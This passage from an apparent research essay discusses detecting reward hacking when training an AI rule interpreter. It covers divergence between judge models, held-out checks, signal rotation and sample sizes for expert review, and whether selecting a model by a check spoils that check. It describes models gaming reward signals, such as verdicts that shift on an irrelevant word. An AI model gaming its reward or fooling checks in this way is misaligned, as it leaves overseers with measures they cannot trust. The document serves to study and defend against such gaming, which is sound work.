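With unlimited training, the pessimists' conclusion is hard to avoid. If a signal gives its highest score to a wrong verdict, an interpreter that maximises the signal will give that verdict, and further training won't correct it. Long training also removes the protection that Shang and colleagues found for improbable outputs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more broadly that an AI system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective tends to cause catastrophe once it is capable enough. They also prove that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

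A short run with a penalty can stop while the signal and fidelity are still rising together. The four premises don't imply that it will stop too late, but they also don't imply that the two will ever rise together, as the early decline in *Better Call Reward* illustrates. To find out whether they are rising together, the developer has to measure something other than the signal.

### Telling gaming from error and disagreement

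An interpreter can disagree with an expert reviewer without gaming the measure. It may have chosen one of several reasonable readings, or it may have made an ordinary mistake. Ordinary mistakes earn no reward, and further training on a good signal should reduce them. The reward itself produces gaming, so gaming becomes more common as the reward rises.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by tracking whether two judge models' scores diverge as training proceeds. One is the judge used in training, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. Every 20 training steps, both grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts. A fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a divergence, because it affects the first measurement as much as the last.

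Comparing the two judges helps with unsettled rules, which have no answer key. Suppose the training judge treats subcontractors as part of the company and the second judge treats them as third parties. They will disagree about C from the start, and a constant gap between them reflects reasonable disagreement. A growing gap is more ambiguous, because the interpreter may be gaming the training judge or adopting that judge's defensible reading.

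The developer can separate these by changing a detail that matters under neither reading, such as whether the request calls the subcontractor a "partner". Someone who thinks subcontractors are part of the company would permit both versions, and someone who thinks they are third parties would block both.

| | Honest error | Reasonable disagreement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers, on a settled case | Agree that the verdict is wrong | Does not arise | Agree that the verdict is wrong |
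| Independent reviewers, on an unsettled case | Find that no reasonable reading explains the verdicts | Split between readings | Find that no reasonable reading explains the verdicts |
| As the signal rises | Stays the same or becomes rarer | The interpreter applies one reading more steadily | The fault becomes more common |
| A change that matters under no reasonable reading | May alter the verdict, as it did before training | Doesn't alter the verdict | Increasingly alters the verdict or its score |

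The best sign of gaming on C would therefore be that the verdict came to depend on the word "partner" during training and that this dependence earns reward. To confirm the cause, the developer can train another copy from the same starting point with a signal that ignores the word. If that copy doesn't develop the dependence, the original signal produced it.

Developers can also test their detection methods on faults they create themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants known biases in a judge model so that researchers can study how they lead to gaming. A developer could make a judge favour the word "partner" and see whether the test for C detects the effect.

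### Checks that training never sees

Developers' main reply to the pessimists is to keep some checks out of training. The developer measures a held-out signal but never uses it as a reward, so training doesn't optimize for it directly. For the customer-data rule, the developer might train on labels and hold out the sensitivity pairs, along with some labels for kinds of recipient that training doesn't cover.

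A second judge model can also serve as a held-out signal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one judge and checked them with three others, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In the check, a response met a criterion only if all three judges agreed that it did. Training and checking used the same prompts and rubrics, so a gap between the scores must come from the judges. Requiring unanimity makes the reference score stricter, which could produce a gap even before training, so the gap's growth is more informative than its size. The design can't detect flaws in the rubric or mistakes that all four judges share. If every judge interprets "consent" as a signed form, the scores will agree while the interpreter blocks the parcels in B.

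The developer can use a held-out signal to decide when to stop training. At regular intervals, the software saves the interpreter and records both measures. If the trained signal keeps rising while the held-out one falls or stays flat over several checks, the developer stops and returns to the last version saved before they diverged. Waiting for several checks avoids stopping because of noise, but it lets the interpreter get somewhat worse during the wait. In *Better Call Reward*, the number of correct answers on the held-out questions fell by a third between steps 15 and 45, so checks every 20 steps would have left little time to react.

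Rotation replaces a signal before the model has learned to exploit it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a related method, updating a proxy with new scores from an expert model. When the proxy learned only from numerical scores, the trained model over-optimised it within 200 steps. Each update corrected the proxy, but the model over-optimised it again within another 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably harder to over-optimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

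Rotating the measures therefore delays gaming for only a limited number of training steps, and it leaves fewer measures to use as independent checks. Once a developer has trained on the sensitivity pairs, a good score on them is weaker evidence of fidelity, even after the developer removes them from the reward. The developer needs a supply of new cases, which expert review can provide.

### How many verdicts to review

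In random expert review, the developer randomly samples verdicts the interpreter gives in use, and experts check them against the rule. The interpreter can't prepare for particular cases because nobody knows in advance which ones the experts will see.

Suppose the interpreter used to get 5 per cent of its verdicts wrong, and the developer wants to know whether the rate has risen to 10 per cent. The developer raises an alarm when the number of errors in the sample reaches a threshold, chosen so that an unchanged interpreter sets off the alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. The binomial distribution gives the following results.

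| Verdicts reviewed | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 5% errors | Chance of an alarm at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% |
| 400 | 28 | 5% | 98% |

A review of 50 verdicts would miss a doubling of the error rate more than half the time. A sample of about 200 is reasonable, and would take an expert about 33 hours to review if each verdict takes ten minutes.

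The table assumes that the developer knows the old error rate exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from a sample, they need about 340 verdicts from before the change and 340 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Experts also make mistakes. If they misjudge one verdict in ten, the apparent error rates are 14 and 18 per cent instead of 5 and 10, and the developer needs more than three times as many verdicts. Having two experts check each apparent error would remove many of the false ones.

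Repeated reviews also produce more false alarms. With 200 verdicts a week, an unchanged interpreter has about a 60 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 20 weeks. Reviewers should therefore check a second sample before withdrawing an interpreter that sets off an alarm.

A simple random sample can miss gaming that affects only one kind of case. If 2 per cent of requests involve subcontractors and the interpreter starts getting all of them wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most two percentage points. The developer should sample rare and difficult kinds of request more heavily and report their error rates separately. For unsettled cases like C, experts should count a verdict as an error only if it hides that the question is open or if no reasonable reading supports it.

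### Whether choosing by a check uses it up

One could object that held-out checks only postpone the problem. If a developer trains ten interpreters and keeps the one that scores best on a held-out check, the developer has optimised for that check. The developer would then need a second check to test the first, and a third to test the second.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that selecting a model with a test differs from training on the test. Its example is about alignment in general but applies equally well to interpreters. Suppose one training method in ten produces a faithful interpreter, and a check passes 90 per cent of faithful interpreters and 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. Of 100 interpreters, 9 faithful and 9 unfaithful ones pass. A developer who tries methods at random until an interpreter passes therefore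 has a 50 per cent chance of getting a faithful one. If the developer instead trains on the check, and unfaithful interpreters can easily learn to pass it, nearly all of them will, and the chance stays at about 10 per cent.

The amount of optimisation also differs. Picking the best of N independent candidates corresponds to a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that Aouad and colleagues use. For ten interpreters this is 1.4 nats, and for a hundred it is 3.6. Selection puts pressure on the check, but it grows slowly and the developer can calculate it.

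This answer depends on the candidates being independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that training runs from the same people and data are likely to share faults. If all ten interpreters take "consent" to mean a signed form, choosing among them won't help. Each failure should also make the developer less confident in the whole approach. If none of a developer's methods can produce a faithful interpreter, and each unfaithful one has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is 65 per cent.

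The reply also denies that holding a check back is always better. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fidelity after passing = odds before × (pass rate if faithful ÷ pass rate if unfaithful)

In the earlier example, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50 per cent chance. Suppose training on the check makes it useless as a test, because every interpreter then passes, but also raises the share of faithful interpreters from 10 to 60 per cent. Training on it is then the better choice. Labels for parcel carriers might work like this, since the interpreter can learn from them what consent can look like. A grader's opinion of how convincing an explanation sounds probably wouldn't, so it is a better candidate for holding back from training.

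Selection becomes more like training when the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an experiment by Wahi in which a modified prompt raised a score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by mimicking the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. Neither failure required changing the model's parameters.

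The regress ends if the last check doesn't guide any choice among candidates. A developer can select an interpreter with one set of held-out cases, then have experts review its verdicts on 200 new cases solely to decide whether to accept it. If they reject it, the developer should record the attempt and draw new cases for the next one. The 200 reviewed cases can then go into training, because they are of little further use as a test but the interpreter can still learn from their labels.
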